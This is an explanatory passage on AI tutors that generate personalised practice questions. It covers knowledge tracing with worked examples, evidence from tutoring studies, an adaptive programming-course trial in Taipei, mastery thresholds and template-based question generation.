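# AI tutors that generate personalised practice questions: benefits, risks and teacher oversight

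## What a question-generating tutor is and what it promises

A question-generating tutor is a computer program that writes practice questions for an individual pupil, marks the answers, and uses the results to choose what comes next. Programs have generated arithmetic drills since the 1960s. Newer ones usually rely on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write and answer questions.

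Suppose two eleven-year-olds in the same class, Nadia and Tom, are practising fractions with the same program. From its records, the program estimates a 0.96 chance that Nadia can add fractions with the same denominator, but only a 0.40 chance that she can add fractions with different denominators. It therefore prompts an LLM to write one word problem on adding fractions with different denominators, with small denominators and a cycling theme, because Nadia listed cycling as an interest. The LLM writes a question about a rider who covers 2/3 of a mile to school and then 1/4 of a mile to a friend's house, to which the answer is 11/12. Tom's estimate for adding fractions with the same denominator is only 0.55, and twice last week he added the denominators as well as the numerators. The program gives him 3/8 + 2/8 with three options, 5/8, 5/16 and 1/8. If he picks 5/16, he has probably made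 the same mistake again, and the program lowers its estimate.

This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The program is an intelligent tutoring system, or tutor, which sets tasks, responds to each answer, and keeps a running estimate of what the pupil knows. Adding fractions with unlike denominators is a skill, or "knowledge component", which is a small piece of knowledge that a pupil can practise and be tested on separately. The tutor's estimates, one for each skill, make up the learner model. Mastery is the level at which the tutor treats a skill as learned, often a set probability of answering correctly. The 5/8 marked correct is the answer key, and 5/16 is a distractor, a wrong option that a pupil with a known misconception would pick. A question bank is a store of questions made before pupils use them. An LLM can fill a bank or write questions on the spot, as it did for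 Nadia.

The designer decides how small a skill should be. In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn gives the example of a student who goes straight from 2.3x = 42.45 to x = 18.46. A designer who wants the tutor to catch rounding errors has to treat the division and the rounding separately, while one who expects students to find such slips alone can treat them as a single move. VanLehn describes tutors as having two loops. The outer loop picks the next task, and the inner loop gives hints and feedback on each step within a task. A question generator supplies the outer loop. Many programs have no inner loop and respond only to the final answer. VanLehn does not count those as intelligent tutoring systems, though the term commonly includes them, and this difference matters when reading the older research.

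### Five things that "personalised" can mean

Nadia's question differed from Tom's in several ways, but a product may vary only one of them. It may vary the skill, keeping Tom on same-denominator addition while Nadia moves on. It may vary the difficulty within a skill, for example by setting 1/2 + 1/4 instead of the harder 5/6 + 3/8. It may also vary the order of skills and questions, which it can do by rearranging a fixed question bank, without writing anything new.

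The other two concern the content of the question. A program can change the story, so that Nadia reads about cycling while the arithmetic stays the same. It can also change the source material, writing questions from a pupil's own notes or from the chapter the class read on Monday.

Products often offer one or two of these five kinds of personalisation. In *Hybridizing adaptive intelligent tutoring systems with generative AI*, Kobylyanskaya, Clerc and colleagues observe that AI tools which write exercises for teachers typically have no method for ordering them for each pupil, and that conversational tutors usually adapt within a single activity but not across a curriculum. Several of the paper's authors work for EvidenceB, a French company whose own tutor personalises the order of exercises but gives largely generic feedback. A product can also use an LLM without personalising practice in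 any of the five senses. In *Balancing Efficacy and Engagement in Interactive Texts*, Bard describes Phosphor, a statistics platform he tried out at Dartmouth College in 2026. It uses an LLM to grade written answers, but each lesson quiz is four questions drawn at random from a bank of 15 to 20.

More adaptation does not always make a tutor more useful. VanLehn calls it a common mistake to build a tutor with an elaborate outer loop that instructors cannot use because their class has to move through the course together.

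### From arithmetic drills to language models

*Computer assisted instruction*, an early account of work at Stanford University, reports that 41 fourth-grade children in Cupertino, California, took daily arithmetic drills on a classroom teletype machine in the spring of 1965. By the end of the next school year, 270 pupils were taking part. Patrick Suppes, who worked on the Stanford programs, later put the total at nearly three-quarters of a million lessons. In *Some perspectives on computer assisted instruction*, he reported significant gains in computational skills wherever schools used the arithmetic program, though he was evaluating a program he had helped develop.

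Soon afterwards researchers realised that in a field like arithmetic the computer could generate problems and solve them, so nobody had to store problems or solutions in advance. Nwana (1990), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a history of the field, credits Leonard Uhr's team in particular with a series of systems that tailored arithmetic problems to a student's performance. The tailoring was crude, and the first version of one system, built at Leeds, modelled the learner with a single integer for the student's level. These generators could produce only drill exercises, in subjects as well structured as mathematics.

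The usual method was to use a template, which is a sentence with gaps and a list of what may go into each gap. *On the Generation of Problems* (Ramani and Newell, 1973) explains that the main weakness of a simple template is that it fills each gap independently, so the values may not fit together. Uhr's remedy was to choose some values at random and calculate the rest from them. The paper also includes questions that a generator produced for a course on artificial intelligence by fitting phrases into question frames. Every question was grammatical and most made sense, but one asked whether anyone had used COBOL, a business programming language, "to accomplish chess".

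From the 1970s, tutoring programs became much better at following a pupil's reasoning. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues built cognitive tutors containing a model that could solve each problem in the ways students were expected to. This let the program comment on every line of working, though people still wrote most of the problems.

LLMs, which became widely available with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, removed the need to write templates by hand and made it possible to generate questions in history, languages and any other subject with text to draw on. However, a template program calculates its answer key from the same numbers it puts in the question, while an LLM generates both as text, so the answer key may not match the question.

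### What reviews found about the older tutors

Researchers tested tutors for decades before LLMs arrived. They report gains in standard deviations (SD), dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of scores among pupils. The most quoted figure comes from the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who wrote in 1984 that human tutoring raises scores by 2 SD, but the evidence for this figure is weak. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, traced it to two studies by Bloom's graduate students, in which the tutored pupils also received special mastery-learning materials. Those materials raised scores by 1.2 SD without a tutor.

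Kulik and Fletcher combined 50 controlled evaluations of computer tutors and found a median gain of 0.66 SD, enough to lift an average pupil to the 75th percentile. They also summarised earlier reviews, including VanLehn's (2011), Ma and colleagues' (2014), and Slavin and colleagues' (2009) review of Cognitive Tutor, a widely used mathematics program that grew out of Anderson's work. The least favourable of the larger reviews, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013), covered only school mathematics and found almost no effect.

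| Review | Studies covered | Typical gain (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Kulik and Fletcher | 50 evaluations, school to adult | 0.66 |
| VanLehn (2011) | 54 comparisons | 0.58 |
| Ma and colleagues | 107 comparisons | 0.43 |
| Slavin and colleagues | 7 studies of Cognitive Tutor in schools | 0.12 |
| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper | 34 samples, school mathematics | 0.01 to 0.09 |

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of test. Kulik and Fletcher found an average gain of 0.73 SD when evaluators wrote their own test and 0.13 SD when they used a standardised one. The standardised tests were mostly used in large school trials of algebra programs, so the difference may also reflect the size of the study and the age of the pupils. But a 1997 study that used both kinds of test also found a larger gain on the evaluators' own tests (0.99 SD) than on the standardised ones (0.36 SD). One can defend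 the evaluators' tests on the grounds that a test should match what the tutor teaches, but a school whose pupils will sit a national exam may care more about the gain on standardised tests.

Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found smaller gains when pupils used a tutor for a full school year or longer, and smaller gains for low achievers than for pupils in general. In *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education*, Létourneau, Deslandes Martineau and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 school studies with 4,597 pupils. They found generally positive effects, which were weaker when the comparison group used a simpler computer program instead of ordinary lessons.

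None of this applies directly to question generators. Kulik and Fletcher's review included only tutors that help pupils while they are working on a problem. A product that only writes a new question and marks the final answer does not give that help.

### Why practice helps, and why questions ran short

The evidence for setting more questions is stronger. *Test Experience, Direct Instruction, and Their Combination Promote Accurate Beliefs* describes an experiment in which college students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down everything they could recall. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but the students who had practised recalling the passage remembered more after two days and after a week. Psychologists call this kind of recall retrieval practice. As *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* explains, both groups in the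 standard design spend the same time on the material, so extra exposure cannot account for the difference.

Retrieval practice works with children as well. Franzoi, Cembrani and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval practice enhances learning in real primary school settings*, had 33 Italian pupils aged 10 and 11 study history texts in their normal lessons. Some reread the text, while others filled in gaps from memory and corrected their errors until every answer was right. On a surprise test a week later, the gap-fillers scored 68% and the rereaders 41%. The sample is tiny, and one class did all the rereading while the other did all the gap-filling. In another comparison, each class tried both methods, and pupils scored 67% with gap-filling and 49% with rereading, but they also had a longer break before the second session when they filled in gaps.

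The benefit can be smaller in ordinary courses. *Terracotta*, which describes software for running experiments inside a course, reports scores of 91.5% against 87.2% on later exam questions in a university psychology class, where most students already scored near the maximum. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* reports an average benefit of about 0.5 standard deviations across many studies, and about 0.4 when students must apply what they learned in a new way.

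These experiments support practice with decent questions, whoever writes them, and none needed the questions to be personalised. They don't show how many questions a pupil needs. The best evidence on that comes from the logs of tutoring programs. Koedinger, Carvalho, Liu and McLaughlin (2023) found that students needed about seven practice opportunities per skill to reach an 80% chance of success. Students who started strong needed about four and those who started weak needed more than 13, although both groups improved at nearly the same rate, roughly 2.5 percentage points per opportunity. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found the same pattern in a large and varied sample in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*. All three work for Carnegie Learning, the company behind Cognitive Tutor.

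At that rate the questions soon run out. If a course has 40 skills and each question exercises one of them, a pupil who needs 13 attempts per skill will use up 520 questions. VanLehn similarly estimates that a 13-week course with ten problems a week needs at least 130 problems, and perhaps 500 if the tutor keeps each student on a unit until they master it. Complex tasks also become less useful over time, because students who have done them tell their friends about them. EvidenceB's tutor has more than 40,000 exercises, all written by expert authors, and Kobylyanskaya and colleagues name the cost of writing them as one of the system's two main limitations.

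Partial automation had already shown that writing questions could be much faster. For SQL-Tutor, which teaches students to query databases, a program generated queries and a person wrote a problem for each query to answer. One author produced 200 problems in about three hours, or less than a minute each.

### The promises and the fears

Supporters of generated questions make three main claims: pupils will get more practice, the practice will fit them better, and teachers will have less to do. These claims are decades old. In 1973, Ramani and Newell listed a larger supply of exercises, with content and difficulty set to suit one student at one stage, among the "frequently cited advantages" of generation. The Stanford project of the 1960s was meant to relieve teachers of "the more routine daily tasks", in the words of *Arithmetic drills and review on a computer based teletype*. LLMs have made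 the first claim easy to believe, since they can produce questions in any quantity. The other two are harder to accept before they are tested. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* (2026) treats individual learning pathways as a "proposed mechanism" that depends on, among other things, the accuracy of the model and the design of the tasks.

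People fear that the questions will be wrong or shallow, and that teachers will lose control of what their pupils practise. Kobylyanskaya and colleagues name factual errors and limited teacher control among the weaknesses of tutors that rely entirely on an LLM. Critics persistently complained that the drill programs were shallow too. In the early Stanford arrangement, teachers introduced each concept, scheduled the topics for practice, and received a daily report on every student. Whether teachers have as large a role with a present-day product depends on how its makers built it.

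Some of the promises conflict. If 30 pupils each receive ten different questions a day, a teacher who wants to check them all beforehand must read 300, which cancels out the work saved. If the program writes each question when the pupil needs it, nobody can check it beforehand. EvidenceB addresses this by generating most exercises in advance, filtering them with an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output), sending those that pass to human experts, and leaving the sequencing to its older algorithm. This approach sacrifices some personalisation for more control over the exercises.

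Mistakes also spread. If the answer key to Tom's question is wrong, the tutor marks his correct answer as an error, the learner model records a weakness he does not have, and his next questions are too easy. So the work of such a tutor is best judged one step at a time:

1. Choose the skill that the pupil should practise next.
2. Write a question for that skill, with an answer key and any distractors.
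3. Fit the question to the pupil's interests, language and needs.
4. Check that the question has one clear answer and that the key gives it.
5. Check that it calls for the intended thinking, and find out from pupils' answers how hard it really is.
6. Give a teacher the chance to see, change or reject it.
7. Measure whether pupils learn more than similar pupils who do without the tutor.

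## Choosing what each pupil practises next

The best-known way to calculate the estimates in a learner model is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Albert Corbett and John Anderson described in 1994 and which many tutors still use. In BKT, a pupil either has or has not mastered each skill. Mastery cannot be observed directly, so each estimate is the probability that the pupil has mastered the skill.

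Four numbers control how the estimate changes after each answer. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, define them in roughly these terms:

- Starting knowledge is the chance that a pupil had mastered the skill before the first question.
- Learning is the chance that a pupil who has not mastered the skill will do so in the course of one question.
- Slip is the chance that a pupil who has mastered the skill answers wrongly anyway.
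- Guess is the chance that a pupil who has not mastered it answers correctly anyway.

Developers usually estimate these values from earlier pupils' answers, using software such as *pyBKT* (2021), a free programming library. A new tutor can start from default values. In TutorShop, a tutoring platform, the defaults are 0.25 for starting knowledge, 0.22 for learning, 0.1 for slip and 0.2 for guess, according to *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2026). With those defaults, three right answers in a row raise the estimated probability that a pupil knows the skill from 0.25 to about 0.99.

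### One answer, worked through

Suppose the tutor's estimate of the probability that Tom can add fractions with the same denominator has risen to 0.6, and that this skill has a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2. He can get the next question right in two ways. He may know the skill and not slip, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, or he may not know it and guess correctly, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The tutor adds these to forecast a 0.62 probability that he will answer correctly.

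If he answers correctly, the tutor divides 0.54, the chance that he knows the skill and gets the question right, by 0.62, the overall chance that he gets it right. This gives a 0.87 chance that he already knew the skill. The tutor then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.13 to allow for the chance that he learned something from the question and its feedback, which brings the new estimate to 0.88.

A wrong answer also has two explanations: a slip (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06) or not knowing the skill (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32). The first makes up 0.06 / 0.38 of the total, or 0.16. After adding a tenth of the remaining 0.84, the tutor has a new estimate of 0.24. With L for the current estimate, S for slip, G for guess and T for learning, the general rule is:

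- after a right answer, L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
- after a wrong answer, L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]
- in both cases, the next estimate = L′ + (1 − L′)T

The mastery threshold is traditionally 0.95, which Nadia, at 0.96, had passed. Two right answers in a row would take Tom past it, to 0.97. If he got the first question wrong, he would then need three right answers in a row.

The guess value has a large effect on this, and a question generator makes it harder to set. Tom's earlier question had three options, so a pupil choosing at random would get it right a third of the time. With that guess value, a right answer takes him from 0.6 to only 0.82, and with a true/false question, to 0.76. One extension of BKT gives every question its own guess and slip values, but it estimates them from past answers. A question that an LLM has just written has none, so the tutor has to use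 values from similar questions.

### What the model leaves out

In the original form of BKT, as *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) explains, a pupil who has mastered a skill never forgets it, and mastering one skill has no effect on the estimate for any other. If Nadia becomes fluent at finding common denominators, her estimate for adding fractions with different denominators does not change until she answers a question on adding them. The model also does not account for how long she took, which wrong answer she gave or whether she partly understood.

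Researchers have added many of these things back. Pradhan and colleagues list versions that include forgetting, the effect of hints, and a starting estimate that depends on the pupil's first answers. A less obvious weakness is that different sets of values can fit the same answers equally well. If pupils often get a skill right at the start, they may already know it or it may be easy to guess, and the two explanations lead to different decisions about who should move on.

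All of this assumes that pupils answer the questions themselves. To the tutor, a pupil who gets the answers from a chatbot looks the same as one who has mastered the skill. *Evidence of Students Resorting to GenAI*, a conference paper from April 2026, looks for signs of this in ALEKS, a widely used program that steers students towards the topics they are ready to learn.

### Can an LLM make the estimate?

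Since 2015 researchers have also trained neural networks on large collections of answer histories to predict whether a pupil will get the next question right. These networks usually predict better than BKT. In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) compared six models on four public data sets, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. BKT scored between 0.51 and 0.57, and the best-known neural model, deep knowledge tracing (DKT), scored between 0.63 and 0.77. Pradhan and colleagues point out that the gap narrows on several data sets when BKT includes forgetting, and that the neural models offer little insight into how a pupil is learning.

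A developer who already uses an LLM to write the questions might prefer simply to give it the pupil's history and ask what the pupil will get right. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues tested this idea in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026), using records from an online learning platform. They trained three specialised models on 12,800 students and tested them on another 1,600. Each model saw a student's first ten answers and then predicted the next 40 one at a time, with the history growing after each one. The LLMs received the same kind of history as text and had to reply "Yes" or "No".

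| Model | Type | Correct predictions | Time per student | Yearly cost for 100,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemKT | Specialised | 72.8% | 0.23 seconds | $1.73 |
| SAKT | Specialised | 72.7% | 0.10 seconds | $0.75 |
| DKT | Specialised | 71.8% | 0.09 seconds | $0.68 |
| Llama 1B, trained further on student answers | LLM | 71.0% | 27 minutes | $11,991 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | LLM | 66.5% | 2 minutes | $1,230 |
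| Qwen2.5 7B | LLM | 64.6% | 55 minutes | $24,741 |
| GPT-4o mini | LLM | 58.6% | 3 seconds | $2,322 |

Students in the test group answered 66.5% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted the student would answer correctly would have matched or beaten every LLM that had no extra training. The best specialised model was only about six percentage points more accurate than such a program, and its predictions were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

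The accuracy result is the most useful of the three, though it covers only small LLMs that were already old by late 2026, and a current large model might do better. Three of the four authors work for Eedi, a mathematics platform, and SemKT is their own model. The times for Llama and Qwen come from an ordinary server with no graphics processor, handling one prediction at a time, which is about the slowest way to run an LLM. The specialised models are at least 600 times cheaper, but a school would hardly notice the difference, because $1,230 a year for 100,000 students is just over a cent each. The better reason to keep a specialised model is that it is trained on thousands of other pupils' answers, while an LLM without this training is given only one pupil's history. Llama, a very small model, closed most of the gap with the specialised models after further training on such data.

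Predicting whether a pupil will answer correctly may not be the best use of an LLM. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a data set for testing LLMs on educational tasks, includes the harder task of predicting the exact answer a student will give. A tutor that could do this could choose which wrong answer to offer Tom as a distractor.

### The Taipei system

An LLM can also supply evidence to a specialised model that does the estimating. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor of this kind, built to teach Python programming to high-school students in Taipei. The course had ten modules in a fixed order. Each module had 40 questions, written by an LLM and checked by staff, with ten at each of four difficulty levels from easy to very hard. The algorithm chose only the difficulty level of the next question.

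Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), which estimates mastery from right and wrong answers, did not suit this course because students could submit code as often as they liked. Nearly everyone was wrong at first, often because of a typing error, and nearly everyone was right in the end, so neither first nor final attempts could reliably distinguish students who had mastered a skill from those who had not.

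The team therefore replaced the yes-or-no state with a continuous one, the number of serious attempts a student would currently need to solve a standard problem. Three values describe how this number falls with practice: the best level the student can reach, their initial distance from it, and their learning speed. Each question multiplies the remaining distance by e^(−speed × (1.2 + d)), where d is the difficulty, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. For a student who needs five attempts now, could eventually need only one, and has a learning speed of 0.2, an easy question reduces the number of attempts from five to 4.1, and a very hard one reduces it to 2.7. The idea that harder questions teach more is thus an assumption of the model, which the team designed by hand to match patterns in a pilot study.

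To follow a real student, the system needs a count of the serious attempts each question took. An LLM reads the student's submissions in order and counts those that change the program's logic, ignoring typos, formatting and repeats. This count explained 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions. An LLM also rates the quality of the student's chats with the built-in chatbot from 1 to 10, giving a high score for asking what a line of code does and a low one for demanding the answer. The chat score, along with timings and code records from earlier modules, helps to predict whether the student will be a fast or slow learner in the next module.

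The estimate comes from a particle filter, a method that keeps many candidate explanations and gives more weight to those that fit the student's results. Each candidate, or particle, is a set of the three values taken from an earlier student's record. Suppose there are only two equally likely candidates. One predicts three serious attempts at the next question, and the other predicts six. If the student makes six, the Poisson distribution, the formula the team used for random counts, makes this result about three times as likely under the second candidate, so that candidate's weight rises from 50% to 76%.

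Finally, the system plans ahead by simulating 50 possible futures of ten questions for each of the four difficulty levels. It adds up a score for each future, picks the level with the best average, and repeats this after every question. The score is highest when the difficulty matches the student's progress. A student who still has more than 60% of the initial distance to cover should get an easy question, and one with 20% or less should get a very hard one, with the two middle levels in between. Each level of mismatch lowers the score by a quarter of a point.

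If the system knew each student's learning speed exactly, it would give the slowest learners in the model (0.1) five easy questions, two medium and two hard before the first very hard one. It would give the fastest (0.5) one easy and one medium question, then skip the hard questions and move to very hard ones.

### What happened in the trial

The course enrolled 1,047 students from ten high schools and ran for about five months, ending in June 2025. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned each student to the adaptive sequence or to a fixed one that went from easy to hard within each module. Both groups had the same lectures, question bank and chatbot. Every student had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard questions per module, usually out of 15. Students took the final exam on paper, without devices, and outside graders marked it.

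Among the 770 students in the main analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher than the fixed group, with a wide 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.28. The fixed group averaged 32 marks out of 100 and the adaptive group between 35 and 36. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already had some Python skill gained 0.008 SD, which is effectively nothing. The difference between these two gains fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

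The trial's strengths are that it was large, lasted for months and, unlike most earlier trials, isolated the effect of question order. Of the 31 earlier comparisons of adaptive teaching that the team lists, it classifies 16 as finding a significant benefit (two only under some conditions or for some students), 12 as finding none and three as mixed. Many of the 16 compared the adaptive order with a random one or also trained the teachers. Two small trials that compared a BKT-based order with an ordinary progression of difficulty found no significant difference.

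The team excluded 94 students who did not sit the exam and 29 whom staff had flagged for cheating, as it had said in advance that it would. It also excluded 154 final-year students, which was not part of that plan. This was sensible, because their course was shorter and technical delays meant that the algorithm only started working a month into it, roughly halfway through. But with those students included, the gain falls to between 0.114 and 0.116 SD and is no longer significant at the 5% level. The exclusions were at least balanced overall, removing 26.7% of the fixed group and 26.2% of the adaptive group.

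The adaptive group completed about as many questions as the other group but spent more time on them, made more attempts and had better-rated chats. In a statistical analysis, the extra time or the extra attempts could account for nearly all of the adaptive group's gain, so the team concludes that personalised sequencing works by keeping students engaged. This is plausible, but the team did not assign engagement at random, and it acknowledges that a hidden factor with a moderate effect on both effort and exam scores could produce the same pattern.

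The adaptive group may also have spent more time and made more attempts simply because its questions were harder on average, not because pupils were more engaged. In the team's simulations, the fixed sequence of 15 questions began with nine easy ones and had an average difficulty of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 3. The adaptive algorithm averaged 2.76 for fast learners and 2.68 for slow ones. If the real course was similar, the difference in average difficulty between the two groups was far larger than the difference between fast and slow learners within the adaptive group.

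The team used its pilot study, in which the computer had set difficulty at random, to try to rule out the possibility that harder questions alone explained the benefit. Harder questions had no significant effect overall in the pilot and seemed to help only students with prior Python skill, whereas the main trial helped beginners. This counts against that explanation, but the pilot analysis had 28 students, too few to settle the question. A third group with a fixed but harder sequence would have been a better test.

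The trial also does not show that the chat and code signals were necessary, because no group had the adaptive algorithm without them. In the simulations, removing the LLM-based information from the starting estimates lowered the average score only from 0.942 to 0.935, where 1 means the difficulty matches the student perfectly. Those simulations used just ten test students and assumed that the team's own model of learning was correct.

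### Is 0.15 SD six to nine months of schooling?

The paper's abstract equates the gain with "6-9 months of schooling by some estimates". The figure comes from a World Bank method that divides a gain by the amount students typically learn in a year, which is about 0.20 to 0.30 SD in countries with strong school systems. Dividing the gain of 0.15 SD by these amounts gives six to nine months. The team did not pick the most flattering number, because it could have used the method's lower international figures, which would have produced a longer period.

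Even so, the conversion is unreliable. The yearly rates describe general schooling, but the exam covered one introductory programming course, and beginners can learn a lot of programming in a few weeks. Taken literally, the conversion would mean that changing the order of the questions added more than five months of learning to a five-month course. It also hides the margin of error, since the full range of 0.02 to 0.28 SD converts to anything from less than a month to nearly a year and a half. A school comparing products should use the 0.15 SD, or the three or four extra marks out of 100.

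### When to stop practising a skill

Whichever model a tutor uses, someone has to decide how high the estimate must be before the pupil moves on. The 0.95 threshold comes from early tutors that used BKT, and developers have carried it over to models where it means something else. BKT estimates the chance that the pupil has mastered the skill, while a neural model estimates the chance that the next answer will be right. With a slip of 0.1, a pupil who had certainly mastered Tom's skill would still have only a 0.9 chance of answering correctly, so a tutor that required 0.95 on that scale would never move the pupil on to another skill.

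Meng and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.80 to each model, using records of American middle-school mathematics. Students would have moved on from a skill 89% of the time with BKT and 11% with DKT. They then scored 12 thresholds on how well students did after moving on, with penalties for extra practice and for students who never moved on. The best average threshold for the neural models ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, depending on the size of the penalties. A supplier that replaces its learner model therefore needs to reset the threshold, and a school can reasonably ask whether it has done so.

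There is some evidence that a stricter threshold makes learning more secure. In *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025) found that students who finished a lesson with an estimate of 0.98 or more did better in the next lesson than reaching 0.95 alone would suggest, but these students may simply be stronger. Better evidence comes from *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, a study of ALEKS. According to Meng and colleagues, it found that a stricter rule modestly improved what students remembered later, though the size of the improvement varied by student and subject.

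Thresholds for moving on hold back mostly weaker pupils. In the most unequal case that Meng and colleagues found, students with the strongest records were 3.26 times as likely to move on as those with the weakest. Raising the threshold sometimes seemed to narrow the gap in later performance, but partly because few weak students had moved on and could be measured. The researchers applied the thresholds to old records, so their results show who would have moved on, but not how extra practice would have affected those held back.

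Extra practice can also put pupils off. In ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, some assignments add a similar problem after each mistake. *When the Finish Line Moves* (2026) warns that this may make pupils less likely to persist, because the end of the assignment feels further away than they expected. A tutor that never runs out of questions could make this worse.

Strong pupils have the opposite problem, which researchers call over-practice. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025) found severe over-practice of some skills in the records of real students using Lynnette, an equation-solving tutor. This happens mainly because one problem can exercise many skills. The average problem in the equation-solving data that Noh and colleagues used involved between five and six skills, so a student who lacked one had to repeat the others to practise it. A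 question generator could avoid much of this by writing a short question on only the missing skill, if it can do so reliably.

### How hard, how mixed and how far apart

Once the tutor has picked a skill, it needs a target for how often the pupil should succeed. Teachers often cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", meaning work just beyond what a pupil can do comfortably, but the idea gives no percentage. The Taipei team turned it into numerical cut-offs, which they set by hand from their pilot data, and tested only one set. The trial therefore supports an algorithm that raises difficulty as students improve, but doesn't show whether they should get 60% or 85% of their questions right. The best rate may well differ between a nervous beginner and a confident student. Meeting any target also depends on difficulty labels, which can be wrong when nobody has tried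 the question yet.

The next choice is whether to finish one skill before starting another (blocking) or to alternate between several (interleaving). Noh and colleagues simulated both, with 1,000 artificial learners based on the records of 261 real students, and found little difference in over-practice. But their simulated learners never forget, so the simulation could not test whether returning to a skill later helps pupils remember it, which is the main reason to do so. The Taipei trial provides no evidence on this either, since all students took the modules in the same order.

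The best guide to spacing is research on retrieval practice, where the benefit of recalling something appeared after days, not minutes. Matayoshi, Uzun and Cosyn (2020), in *Studying Retrieval Practice in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, note that many of the laboratory experiments involved memorising words or facts, which is quite different from adding fractions. A tutor that relies on basic BKT will not schedule reviews by itself, because an estimate of 0.97 in September will still be 0.97 in March if the pupil has not practised the skill since. The usual version with forgetting only partly solves this, because it applies the same chance of forgetting between one question and the next, whether the gap is a minute or a month. Designers who want pupils to return to old skills generally need a separate rule, such as a few review questions each week on skills that the learner model lists as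 mastered.

### How much choice pupils keep

Some tutors let pupils choose the skill and then pick a question for it. Noh and colleagues cite research in which this made pupils more engaged and more likely to reflect on their progress. The danger is that pupils choose badly, and the simulation suggests when that would lead to a lot of unnecessary practice. It compared eight ways of choosing, including picking the weakest skill, the one nearest to mastery, or one at random. Seven of them led to little over-practice, with averages of 1.7 unnecessary practice opportunities in equation solving and 3.2 in reading graphs.

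The exception was a cautious strategy, in which the learner always picks the skill whose estimate would fall least after a wrong answer. These learners kept returning to what they already knew and averaged about 30 unnecessary practice opportunities in equation solving and 29 in graphs. Earlier research had found real students avoiding losses in this way. Pupils may be more likely to do this when a tutor displays its estimates, because they can see their progress bar shrink.

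A mild restriction fixed the problem. When the program offered only the unmastered skills closest to the threshold, over-practice among the cautious learners fell to 1.8 and 3.2, the same as for everyone else. In equation solving, leaving the choice of skill open but favouring harder problems worked almost as well. Neither restriction made much difference to learners who were already choosing sensibly. Unlike the simulated learners, real pupils change their habits and sometimes give up, so a classroom trial might find a smaller benefit. Still, a short menu of suitable skills is easy to build, and it would let Nadia decide what to work on without spending the whole lesson on fractions she can already add.

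## Writing a question for a stated skill

Nadia's tutor has chosen a skill, adding fractions with different denominators, and must now produce a question on it. It could fill in a template, turn a sentence from her textbook into a question, or prompt an LLM. The sum from her earlier question, 2/3 + 1/4, is a fair test of all three methods.

### Filling in a template

Researchers call the template method automatic item generation, an "item" being a test question. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, divide it into three steps. A specialist takes a good question and decides which of its words and numbers can change. Specialists then list the permitted values and work out which ones can go together. Finally, a program fills the gaps with the permitted combinations. Nadia's question would become:

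> [Name] cycles a/b of a mile to school and then c/d of a mile to [place]. How far is that altogether?

The rules might be these:

- b and d are different numbers from 2 to 6, with no common factor above 1.
- Both fractions are in their lowest terms, and their total is less than 1.
- The answer key is (ad + bc)/(bd).
- The distractors are (a + c)/(b + d), (a + c)/(bd) and (ad + bc)/(2bd), each of which results from a particular mistake.

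For 2/3 + 1/4, the program calculates a key of 11/12 and distractors of 3/7, 3/12 and 11/24. Without the first two rules, it could set 1/2 + 2/4, where two of the distractors, 3/6 and 8/16, are equal, so a sharp pupil would realise that neither could be right.

This template is limited because its rules allow only 17 different sums. Adding ten names and ten places would turn them into 1,700 questions, but a pupil would soon notice the repetition. Gierl and Lai report that test developers call such near-copies "clones" or "Franken-items". More elaborate templates put gaps inside other gaps, so that whole phrases change as well as single words. The method also works outside mathematics. Gierl and Lai's main example is a medical question about hernias, in which the patient's age, pain and test results all have to fit together.

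Once somebody has tested a template's rules, the arithmetic is right in every question, so checking takes little work. Most of the cost comes at the start. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Automatic Item Generation* estimates that templates become cheaper than writing by hand only when a developer needs at least 173 to 247 questions in one narrow area of school mathematics. Nadia's template produces 17 sums, so it would take more than ten like it to reach that range.

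### Using a sentence from the textbook

A program can also generate questions from prose. *Open-Ended Questions Need Personalized Feedback*, by Van Campenhout, Dittel and colleagues, describes how VitalSource, an electronic-textbook company, does this. An algorithm picks out the most important sentences, and the program discards any with fewer than five words or more than 40. It then rules out trivial and ambiguous words and makes a fill-in-the-blank question from each key term that remains.

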